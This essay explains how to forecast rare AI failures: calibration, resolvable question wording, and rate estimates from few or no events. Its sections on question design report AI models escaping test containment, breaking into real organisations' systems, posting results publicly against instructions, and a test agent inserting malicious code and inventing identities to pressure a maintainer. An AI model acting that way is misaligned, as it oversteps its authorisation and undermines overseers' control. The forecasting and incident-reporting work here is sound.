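# Forecasting rare, high-impact AI failures from judgement and base rates

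## Personal probabilities and measured frequencies

Forecasting rare, high-impact AI failures means putting a probability, and where possible a date, on kinds of serious harm from artificial intelligence that have seldom or never happened. One example is an AI agent (a program that takes actions by itself, such as running code or moving money) causing heavy losses by doing something nobody authorised. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Forecasters borrow methods from actuaries and safety engineers, who count past failures, and from intelligence analysts and political forecasters, who judge events that have no long record. Both groups express probabilities as percentages, so it is easy to confuse a measured frequency with a personal judgement.

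A measured frequency is the number of times an event occurred divided by the number of opportunities for it. For example, an engineer who sees 20 failures in 1,000 runs can report that 2% of the runs failed. A personal probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know. Someone who writes "I put loss of control by 2030 at 2%" is giving a personal probability, because 2030 will come only once and they have no repeated trials to count.

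A forecaster might be asked, for example, whether an AI agent acting outside its authorisation will cause at least $100 million in damage or ten deaths between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030. Any answer would be a personal probability, but a sensible forecaster would still want every relevant measured frequency she could find before giving one.

### What makes each number right or wrong

Risk analysts usually work with frequencies. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts the yearly risk of dying in the United States at 1 in 8 million for floods, 1 in 9 million for earthquakes and 1 in 3.5 million for terrorist attacks, the last based on data from 1970 to 2007. Such a figure is wrong if someone has miscounted the deaths or the population, but it can also mislead when the count is correct. The terrorism figure would have been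 far lower if the data had stopped in 2000, before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes the same problem with coins, since a fair coin may land heads in nine of ten tosses, and a coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1 whatever its bias.

The more common mistake is to apply a frequency measured in one kind of case to a different kind. If 2% of runs failed when last year's model did short tasks under supervision, that rate may be a poor guide to how often a newer model will fail when it works unsupervised for days with access to a company's payment system.

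It is harder to say what would make a personal probability wrong. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance of a failure by 2030 and none happens, the outcome fits 0.1% and 20% as well as 2%. We can check whether the forecast agrees with her other probabilities, and whether her forecasts as a whole match what happens.

Philosophers call this agreement coherence, and their usual argument for it is based on betting. The argument treats your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 5% probability that the first $100 million failure will happen in 2027 or 2028, 5% that it will happen in 2029 or 2030, and 6% that it will happen at any time in those four years. An opponent offers bets that pay $100. He sells her the two half-period bets for $5 each and buys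 the whole-period bet from her for $6. Any payouts cancel, so he keeps $4 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees someone a loss in this way is called a Dutch book, and no one can make one against a person whose probabilities obey the standard rules of probability.

People can easily give inconsistent probabilities when the numbers are small. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends putting probabilities on existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. She imagines a sceptic who puts that risk at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the existential risk to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one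 in 100,000, already ten times the sceptic's total. Given the first two estimates, the attack could justify raising the risk to at most one in 10,000.

Coherence is still a weak requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can be perfectly coherent while giving probability 0.999 to the claim that a particular sentence rules the universe. Probabilities also have to be checked against what happens, and a single outcome is not enough. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes an analyst who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election that the candidate then loses. Nobody can tell from that one case how much was bad judgement and how much was bad luck. With many statements made at 70%, anyone can check whether about 70% of them came true.

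### Calibration and discrimination

That check tests calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The table shows three invented forecasters answering the same 100 invented questions.

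| Questions | Events that happened | Share that happened | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| 30 | 9 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 95% |

Forecaster A is well calibrated and also good at sorting likely events from unlikely ones. Forecaster B gives every event a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 events happened, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which questions to worry about. Forecaster C sorts the questions as well as A does but gives every one too high a probability. It is tempting to forecast rare failures as B does, because a person who gives 1% to every proposed disaster may turn out well calibrated without ever having told a dangerous system from a safe one.

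Real forecasters show the same split. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares the predictions of the scientists in charge of trials with the results. The investigators' forecasts of reaching a trial's main goal averaged 59.6%, and 43.3% of the trials reached it. Their discrimination was moderate all the same, at 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The figure is the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure.)

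Intelligence analysts erred the other way, by being underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) followed up 1,514 forecasts from one Canadian intelligence unit and found discrimination of 0.94 on that scale, but the stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes then used a single formula to push every forecast towards 0 or 1, turning 25% into about 8%, for example. This reduced the average gap to 4.2 points. They tuned the formula on the same forecasts that they tested it on, so new forecasts would probably gain less. A formula of this kind can correct calibration once there are enough outcomes to tune it on, but it cannot improve discrimination because it leaves the forecasts in the same order.

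### Reference class, exposure, hazard and precursor

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens in a reference class. A reference class is a set of past cases treated as similar enough to the current one. Choosing the class takes judgement, because any case belongs to many classes. For example, a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80 might also be a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and each of these three groups has its own survival rate. The choice does limited harm in car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that estimates might differ by 20% or so from one dataset to another.

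Estimates for AI vary far more widely. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence causes human extinction by 2070, and found starting points from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Treating such a system as one more alleged extinction threat, alongside asteroids and engineered pandemics, gave a weighted average of about 0.005% over fifty years. Treating it as one more threatening invention gave about 4%, more than 700 times as much. Nobody has observed a human extinction, so the 4% comes largely from the statistical assumption he began with. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and it is mainly useful for showing which comparison someone must accept to reach a high or low estimate.

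The hypothetical question about the $100 million failure has closer reference classes, such as large software failures or losses caused by employees who exceeded their authority. These classes will also give different base rates, but there are at least some events of that size to count.

A base rate also needs a denominator. This is the exposure, or the number of opportunities for failure, measured in units such as system-years, miles driven or agent sessions (a session is one run of an agent on a task). Four failures in a thousand sessions is a much higher rate than four in a billion, but for AI systems the denominator is often missing. Hazard is the rate at which an event happens at a given moment, if it has not happened yet. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one session in 100 million ends in a failure large enough to count. At 1 million sessions a year the hazard is 0.01 a year.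 At 10 million it is 0.1 a year, though no single session has become more dangerous. A forecaster who tracks only the safety of each system, and not how many are running, will miss this increase.

A precursor is a lesser event that could lead to the serious failure or resembles its early stages. An example would be an agent that copies a password it was never given but loses access before it does any damage. Precursors matter because they are more common than serious failures, and Hickman argues that much of the value of forecasting catastrophe lies in identifying them. They are an imperfect substitute for observed disasters, because a forecaster must also know what share of precursors lead to disaster, and that share is hard to learn before any disaster has happened.

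### Doubt about the event and doubt about the rate

A forecaster can be unsure whether an event will happen but quite sure how likely it is. The standard example is a fair coin. Most people give heads a 50% probability and are highly confident in that figure. Friedman and colleagues use this example to separate probability from confidence, by which they mean how sound a basis the forecaster thinks she has for her estimate. Forecasters can rarely be as confident in the probabilities they give for rare AI failures.

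Two people might both give a 10% probability to a serious failure in a four-year period (the numbers are invented). One knows the failure rate, as an insurer might. The other thinks the systems are equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 1% chance of failure per period, or fairly dangerous, with a 19% chance. These average to 10%, which is all she needs for a single bet on a single period.

The two forecasters start to disagree once evidence comes in. Suppose the rate stays the same from one period to the next, and a failure happens. The person who knew the rate still forecasts 10% for the following period. The other now thinks it 95% likely that she lives in the dangerous world, so her forecast rises to about 18%. If no failure had happened, it would have fallen only to about 9%. The figure 10% alone doesn't show this difference, so a forecast is more useful when the forecaster also says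 which rates she thinks possible and what would change her mind.

### Do unique events have probabilities?

An old objection holds that the second statement at the start, about loss of control by 2030, should not be given a number. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought probability estimates were "of no real value" unless they came from large amounts of reliable data. John Maynard Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about matters without a scientific basis for calculation. Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on long-run frequencies, went furthest, holding that the probability of death had no meaning when applied to one person.

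Von Mises's position rules out too much. He defined probability by infinite sequences of trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, because every real sequence is finite, this definition would deny a probability of death to a million people as well as to one. Mellers and colleagues report a broader reply, that every event is unique in some respect and that whether it looks unique depends on the reference class. Insurers price car journeys even though no two are the same. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock notes that an exit could also be classed as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement.

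We now have evidence that Mill and Keynes did not have. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments on questions such as who would become president of Russia. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 such events. No single outcome could show whether the forecasters' probabilities were well calibrated, but scoring many forecasts together could. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) examined 494,552 of the forecasts, on 344 questions, in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* and found that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%.

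Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters' exact percentages carried more information than a simple "likely" or "unlikely" by rounding the forecasts and measuring how much accuracy fell. Rounding to two values increased the average error by 31%. Rounding to the seven ranges that US intelligence agencies attach to phrases such as "very unlikely" increased it by only 0.7%, though by more for the best forecasters. So the exact numbers did carry information, but for most forecasters not much more than seven well-chosen phrases would.

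The tournaments cannot show that forecasting skill extends to AI catastrophe. Forecasters made their predictions on average 76 days before a question closed, while the invented question runs for four years. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. The election record is not a good reason to believe that prediction. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider human extinction from AI far more unusual than the collapse of the Soviet Union or a Greek exit from the eurozone, and conclude that estimates of its probability are too poorly grounded to justify public policy.

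That objection is better than Mill's, because someone can accept that the number means something and still ask why anyone else should act on it. It is strong against a probability of extinction, because nobody will ever be able to score that forecast against an outcome and the available reference classes give such widely different estimates. It is weaker against the $100 million question, which has a closing date and a threshold that ordinary accidents and frauds have crossed before.

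Even there, measured frequencies and personal probabilities are both hard to get right for rare AI failures. There are few serious events to count, perhaps none, and developers replace their leading systems within months, so by the time there are enough events for a decent count, fewer people use the systems it covers. Forecasters who rely on judgement get little feedback. Moore and colleagues list timely and unambiguous feedback among the things that reduce overconfidence, and the political experts whom Tetlock had earlier found persistently overconfident did not get it. A forecaster who gives 5% to the invented question in January 2027 may wait until the end of 2030 for an answer, and if it is "no", she will have little evidence of whether she should have said 1% or 15%.

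## Writing a question that can be settled

A forecasting question about AI that runs to the end of 2030 should be worded so that it will have a definite answer by then. Most worries about AI are too vague for that. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who publishes forecasting questions about AI, notes that people will claim "AIs can never reason" but not that an AI will never beat a human at Go, because events could refute the claim about Go. "AI agents might get out of hand" is also too vague to refute. To turn it into a question, a forecaster has to decide which event counts, how much harm it must do, how the AI must have caused the harm, what dates it must fall between, who will judge, and how to settle the question if the evidence stays secret.

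### The event and the harm

The question's writer first has to specify what the AI must do and whose wishes it must go against. On Manifold, a prediction site where people bet mostly with play money, the question *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent* needed a note explaining that "user" means the user of the new hardware, not the person who first ran the AI.

Authorisation can be just as unclear. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes security exercises in which models from the AI company Anthropic broke into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts set no limits on what the models could enter and stated that they had no internet access. Whether the models exceeded their authorisation depends on whether a judge goes by the prompts or by what Anthropic would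 have allowed if asked. The question writer should also specify whether tests count. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* covers only a "deployed" system, so a strict judge could exclude these break-ins.

A forecasting question about harm needs to define the harm with a number. On Metaculus, a site where people submit probabilities without betting, forecasters answering *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) gave May 2024 as their median date for the first report of an AI agent doing "significant real-world harm". A year after that date, nobody had yet resolved the question, meaning ruled on its answer.

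A question with a dollar threshold has to specify which losses count. When a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek became popular, technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value, and a reader of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a forum post that compares such questions, asked whether that would count. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* generally excludes stock-market swings and damage added up over several incidents. It counts each death as $10 million. The invented question uses the same rate, since its thresholds are $100 million in damage or ten deaths, but it doesn't add the two together. An accident with five deaths and $60 million in damage would come to $110 million by Manifold's method but would reach neither of the invented question's thresholds.

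Adding up separate events can turn a question into one about a different subject. Another Manifold market is about whether AI will be blamed for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035. It could resolve "yes" because deaths from self-driving cars accumulated over the years, even if the cars had saved lives by being safer than human drivers.

A question also needs a rule on whether the costs of the response count. In a RAND Forecasting Initiative question on cyberattacks against infrastructure, a two-hour outage or a loss of over $1 million counts, but disruption caused only by defenders switching systems off as a precaution does not. For a runaway agent, precautionary shutdowns could be a large part of the total cost.

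### Cause, dates and judges

An AI system can cause a disaster, contribute to it, or merely be running when it happens. In an invented case, an AI agent wipes a company's customer database, and the company loses $150 million because its staff had stopped making backups. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an incident if AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, according to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, so this case qualifies. It also passes a "but for" test, because the loss would not have happened without the AI, though the staff's carelessness was also necessary.

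Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* is stricter because it requires the AI to be the "primary cause", which roughly means the party legally or morally at fault. A bridge collapse counts if an AI designed the bridge and no human reviewed the design. The database case might or might not count under this test. If an electrical fault had destroyed the database while the agent was running, the case would fail both the "but for" and the "primary cause" test, though a newspaper might still call it an AI failure.

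The act, the harm and the evidence may all have different dates. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found break-ins by its models, the earliest from April. A question that closes on 31 December should therefore allow time afterwards for evidence of what happened in December to emerge.

Someone also has to rule on the question, and the choice of judge can decide the answer. In July 2026, models from OpenAI escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its labels, has more than one entry for the episode. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is labelled as disruption of critical infrastructure, while OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) is labelled as harm to property. A question about critical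 infrastructure that relied on this monitor would have had a different answer depending on which of these entries was used.

A question is safer if it names a judge and states a standard of proof. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026* requires a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning each condition must be more likely true than not.

A judge can't rule on a loss that a company has kept secret. If a question resolves as "no" whenever public evidence is missing, forecasters are estimating the chance that the event both happens and becomes public. Suppose a serious failure has a 10% chance of happening and an 80% chance of becoming public if it does. The right forecast is then 8%. A question writer could cancel the question when there is strong suspicion without proof, but then nobody learns how accurate the forecasts were.

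### What counts as loss of control

Authors often rely on the phrase "loss of control" to settle several of these decisions, but its definitions differ widely. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), IST's main report on the subject, comes close to the strict sense, in which control is all but impossible to regain. Its definition requires that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted outcomes. It also cites the International AI Safety Report 2025's distinction between active loss of control, where the AI undermines its overseers, and passive loss, where people stop overseeing it. A question about agents that break rules would miss the passive kind.

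A US Senate bill of September 2025 defines loss of control much more broadly, to include any AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. IST describes an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to an internal channel, but spent about an hour finding a way out of its test environment so that it could post them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is loss of control under the bill, but it would meet the strict definition only if OpenAI had been unable to stop the model or undo what it did.

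IST's schema grades the evidence instead of setting a single threshold. It uses seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, drift in behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal nobody intended). "Production" in the table means systems in real use.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or production |
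| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator; signs still sporadic |
| 3 | Production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system or context; signs growing more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
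| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

In August 2026, IST placed three sets of events at Level 2. Two were the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. The third came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. IST said it chose Level 2 because the agents had got from tests into real systems and every case involved the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

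Some of these cases belong at a higher level under the schema's wording. IST itself finds two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, which meets a condition for Level 3. It finds three in the UK case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and three in a single case is a condition for Level 4. The schema doesn't make clear whether all the conditions in the Level 4 group must hold. If they must, the UK case falls short, because the UK institute found no evidence of harm and such incidents were not widespread. The case could still belong at Level 3, which IST's analysis does not discuss. IST's best defence is probably that a few escapes from badly contained tests are still sporadic, which is how the schema describes Level 2. Similar incidents across many ordinary deployments would have been hard to rate below Level 3.

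A forecaster asked whether events will reach Level 3 by 2028 therefore needs to know whether IST or someone else using the same table will decide if they have reached it.

### Three public questions and the cases they get wrong

Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The decisive phrase is "precipitated by AI malfunction". *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that the detailed criteria require an AI system "behaving unexpectedly" and exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI. Suppose a company leaves an agent unsupervised for a weekend and it destroys $2 billion of other people's data. The question would resolve as "no", even though this is just the sort of event that worries people. The exclusion might remove almost every agent disaster, since people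 can nearly always say afterwards that someone should have been watching.

*Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) required the disaster to be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. A blackout that the press wrongly blamed on AI could count, while a real AI attack that investigators could not trace would not. Forecasters put the probability at 1%, and the question resolved as "no". That shows no such attribution took place, but an untraced attack could still have happened.

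Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is the closest to the invented question, with a threshold of $100 million in 2026. In May 2026, bettors gave it a 25% chance. An AI system meets the definition if it evades oversight, behaves autonomously in harmful ways, or merely operates "in ways not intended by its developers". Under that last criterion, an airline chatbot that misquoted fares until the airline had lost $100 million could count, even though the airline could have switched it off at any time. The rules also require public documentation by 31 December 2026, so the question would resolve "no" if a December loss first appeared in the company's accounts in March.

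### Conditional questions

The answer to some questions is a conditional probability, such as the probability of a $100 million failure if companies let AI agents make large payments without human approval by 2030. It doesn't include how likely companies are to allow such payments by then.

A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave about a 40% chance that artificial superintelligence would arrive within ten years, and about a 70% chance that AI would cause a million deaths if it did. Multiplying the two gives 28%, and the forecaster's overall probability is that plus the chance of AI causing a million deaths without superintelligence. If a newspaper compared this forecaster's conditional 70% with someone else's overall 28%, the two people would seem to disagree sharply even though they might hold the same view.

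The general rule is:

P(failure) = P(failure if condition holds) × P(condition holds) + P(failure if it does not) × P(condition does not hold)

In the payments example, using invented numbers, the condition has a 60% chance of being met. The failure has a 12% chance if the condition is met and a 3% chance if it isn't, so its overall probability is 0.12 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0.4, or 8.4%.

Readers can easily mistake a conditional probability for the probability of the event itself. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure. The chance of an AI catastrophe is that figure multiplied by the chance that a global catastrophe occurs. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* did this calculation with earlier figures, 40% for AI as the cause and 33% for a catastrophe this century, and got 13.2%. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI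 kills more than 1 million people* (2024) stood at 69%, but that was the chance that the policy response would be insufficient if the deaths happened, not the chance that they would happen.

Conditional questions are useful because they can show that two people agree about how dangerous a technology is and disagree only about when it will arrive. But if the condition never comes true, nobody can score the forecast. The forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. Companies that let agents make large payments may be careless in other ways too, and some of the 12% would then be due to that carelessness rather than to the payments.

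### The invented question in full

The question that has run through these examples can now have rules, all of them invented:

> Will an AI agent acting outside its authorisation cause at least $100 million in damage or ten deaths between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030?

- An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Agents in tests count.
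- An action is outside an agent's authorisation if the people running the agent had not permitted it, on a fair reading of their instructions. An agent that obeys a criminal's order to rob a bank is within its authorisation. An agent that an outsider tricks into robbing its owner is not.
- Damage means direct losses from a single event, in 2026 dollars, including repairs and precautionary shutdowns but not falls in share prices. Judges do not convert deaths into dollars.
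- The harm must be such that it would not have happened without the unauthorised action. Human carelessness may have contributed.
- The harm must reach the threshold by 31 December 2030, and public evidence of it must appear by 31 December 2031.
- Three judges, whom the author names before 2027, decide by majority whether the conditions are more likely than not to be true. Without public evidence the answer is "no".

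The judges would still have to argue about hard cases, such as what counts as a fair reading of the prompts that Anthropic's models received. But each rule settles a dispute that would otherwise come up after the event, when people would have a stake in the answer.

Small changes to the wording produce a different forecast. The table applies four versions to four invented cases.

| Invented case | As worded | Threshold of $1 billion or 100 deaths | Official confirmation required | "Outside its authorisation" dropped |
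|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a hospital group's records against instructions; $150 million lost; good press evidence, no official finding | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trading agent loses $400 million within limits its bank set; regulator confirms | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gang orders its agent to steal $1.2 billion; police confirm | No | No | No | Yes |
| Agent escapes a test and halts a payment network; $1.3 billion lost; public inquiry confirms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

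Raising the threshold can only lower the probability, because every $1 billion failure is also a $100 million failure. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compared Metaculus's malfunction question, which forecasters put at 80%, with a version that requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, which they put at 25%. Small groups of bettors sometimes give the higher threshold a higher probability. The same post found Manifold markets at 55% for an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people and 56% for one that kills at least 10,000.

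If the question requires official confirmation, people also have to forecast whether an authority will investigate and publish in time. Their probability could rise because a government had passed a reporting law, even if the agents hadn't changed. Without the words "outside its authorisation", the question would also count bad trades and ordinary theft carried out by an agent. The probability would be higher but a poor guide to how often agents exceed their permissions.

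### Faults to look for

- "Significant" or "serious" stands where a number should be.
- The rules do not say whether separate losses add up, or how deaths compare with dollars.
- Any human mistake is enough to turn a "yes" into a "no".
- The deadline for evidence falls on the same day as the deadline for the event.
- Nobody in particular has the job of deciding.
- The question is about what people report or believe, but readers take it to be about what happened.
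- Someone has compared a probability that depends on an "if" with one that does not.

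## Estimating a rate from few or no events

A forecaster trying to measure how often $100 million agent failures occur may find no events to count. A count of zero is still evidence, but its strength depends on how many opportunities for failure there were.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 sessions without a serious failure. Its measured failure rate is zero, but its true rate could be higher. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 without a failure, while one that fails on average once in ten would almost never do so. We can therefore ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record of this length would be surprising.

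If every session has the same chance p of failing, and no session affects another, the chance that all n sessions go well is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the limit is the value of p that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

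p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 sessions without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, or about 1 in 333.

The bound means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no events. This does not imply a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. That would be a personal probability, which depends on what the forecaster believed before she saw the record.

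The rule also shows how long a clean record must be. A rate of 3/n would produce an average of three failures in n sessions, so a clean record is good evidence only against rates that should have produced at least three. To show that serious failures happen in fewer than one session in 100 million, developers would need 300 million clean sessions, which would take 30 years at a hypothetical 10 million sessions a year. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

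### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the AI systems with the best records of exposure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

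Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. For a count of x events, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that self-driving cars were safe enough before release by test-driving alone.

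The robotaxi operator Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the whole 275 million, mostly while carrying passengers. It adds more than 4 million miles a week. But 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, and according to *Robotaxi services compete on price and safety records*, the US road safety regulator has recorded two deaths in incidents involving Waymo vehicles since 2021. If both happened in driverless operation, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles, which Waymo could reach before the end of 2027 if there were no more deaths. The national death rate is also only a rough standard for cars that have driven mainly on city streets. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

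Serious injuries are common enough to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo's figures imply that it had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo had no such crashes in three cities, which makes those cities a good test of how much can be inferred from a count of zero. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Waymo's mileage and its estimates of human crash rates.

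| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none if Waymo were only as safe as humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there. The Atlanta record is weak evidence, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a clean record about one time in seven.

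These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent one reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It counts only crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police, and finds that Waymo had 68% fewer of them per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo drove few miles, its rate was 4% higher than the human one.

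All these rates include crashes that other people caused. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. To estimate how often the software makes a dangerous mistake, a forecaster would have to count different events.

### A forecast after no events

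When few or no events have occurred, a wide range of rates can fit the record, so an upper bound on the rate is not a forecast. Suppose that by January 2027 agents have been in wide use for three years (an invented figure) and none has caused a failure large enough to count under the invented question. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next four years would be 98%. But a rate of almost zero would also fit the record, and would put that chance close to zero.

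To get a single probability, the forecaster has to say how plausible she found each possible rate before she saw the record. Statisticians call this a prior. A convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which gives each yearly rate λ a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

The shape parameter of the gamma prior, a, acts roughly like the number of events the forecaster has already seen, and the rate parameter, b, like the number of years she has watched. Setting b to zero means she claims no earlier years of observation.

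If the rate is λ, the chance of no event in T years is e^(−λT). Multiplying the prior by this chance gives her new weights, which are again a gamma distribution, with shape a and rate parameter T. She then averages the chance of no event in the next t years, e^(−λt), over those weights. The average is (T/(T+t))^a, so

P(at least one event in the next t years) = 1 − (T/(T+t))^a

With T = 3 and t = 4, the fraction T/(T+t) is 3/7. The first column of results below gives the forecast for three values of a. The other two columns give it for a longer record without failures and for one failure in the three years, which raises the exponent to a + 1. All the records are invented.

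| Shape a | No failure in 3 years | No failure in 30 years | One failure in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 1% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 6% | 72% |
| 1 | 57% | 12% | 82% |

After only three years without a failure, a forecast depends mostly on the prior. Three forecasters with the same evidence and formula but different priors can give 8%, 35% and 57%. Another 27 years without a failure would lower all three forecasts, but the highest would still be roughly ten times the lowest. A single failure would bring the forecasts much closer together.

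Each of these values of a builds in an assumption about the rate. With a = 1, the forecaster starts by treating all rates as equally likely, so she gives as much weight to rates between 10 and 11 disasters a year as to rates between 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, she puts far more weight on rates close to zero. Statisticians often use 0.5 by default, but this convention isn't based on evidence about AI agents.

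A better approach is to put some evidence into the prior. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster studies large software failures and frauds by employees, and concludes that a comparable technology would cause a disaster of this size about once in 50 years. She gives this estimate about as much weight as 25 years of direct observation, so she sets a to 0.5 and b to 25. Her forecast for the next four years would be about 7% without the three clean years and 6% with them. The three years still change the forecast very little, but she can now justify it by her choice of reference class, and someone who thinks it too low can explain which comparison is wrong.

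### Counting precursors

A forecaster can also estimate the rate from precursors. Suppose agents cause 20 precursors a year, such as taking credentials they were never given, and 1 in 500 escalates into a failure that meets the threshold. Both figures are invented. The calculation is:

- 20 × 1/500 = 0.04 serious failures a year
- 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 expected over four years
- 1 − e^(−0.16) = 15% chance of at least one

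The last step converts an expected number of failures into the chance of at least one, assuming that failures happen independently and at a steady rate.

The result depends heavily on the escalation rate. The probability would be 55% if 1 in 100 precursors escalated and 1.6% if 1 in 5,000 did. The forecaster cannot tell from the precursor record which rate is right. Three years at 20 a year is 60 precursors, and if none escalated, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 1 in 20, on the escalation rate. At 20 precursors a year, that allows up to one disaster a year, the same bound she already had from three years without a disaster. To show from the record alone that fewer than 1 in 500 escalate, she would need 1,500 precursors without a disaster, which would take 75 years.

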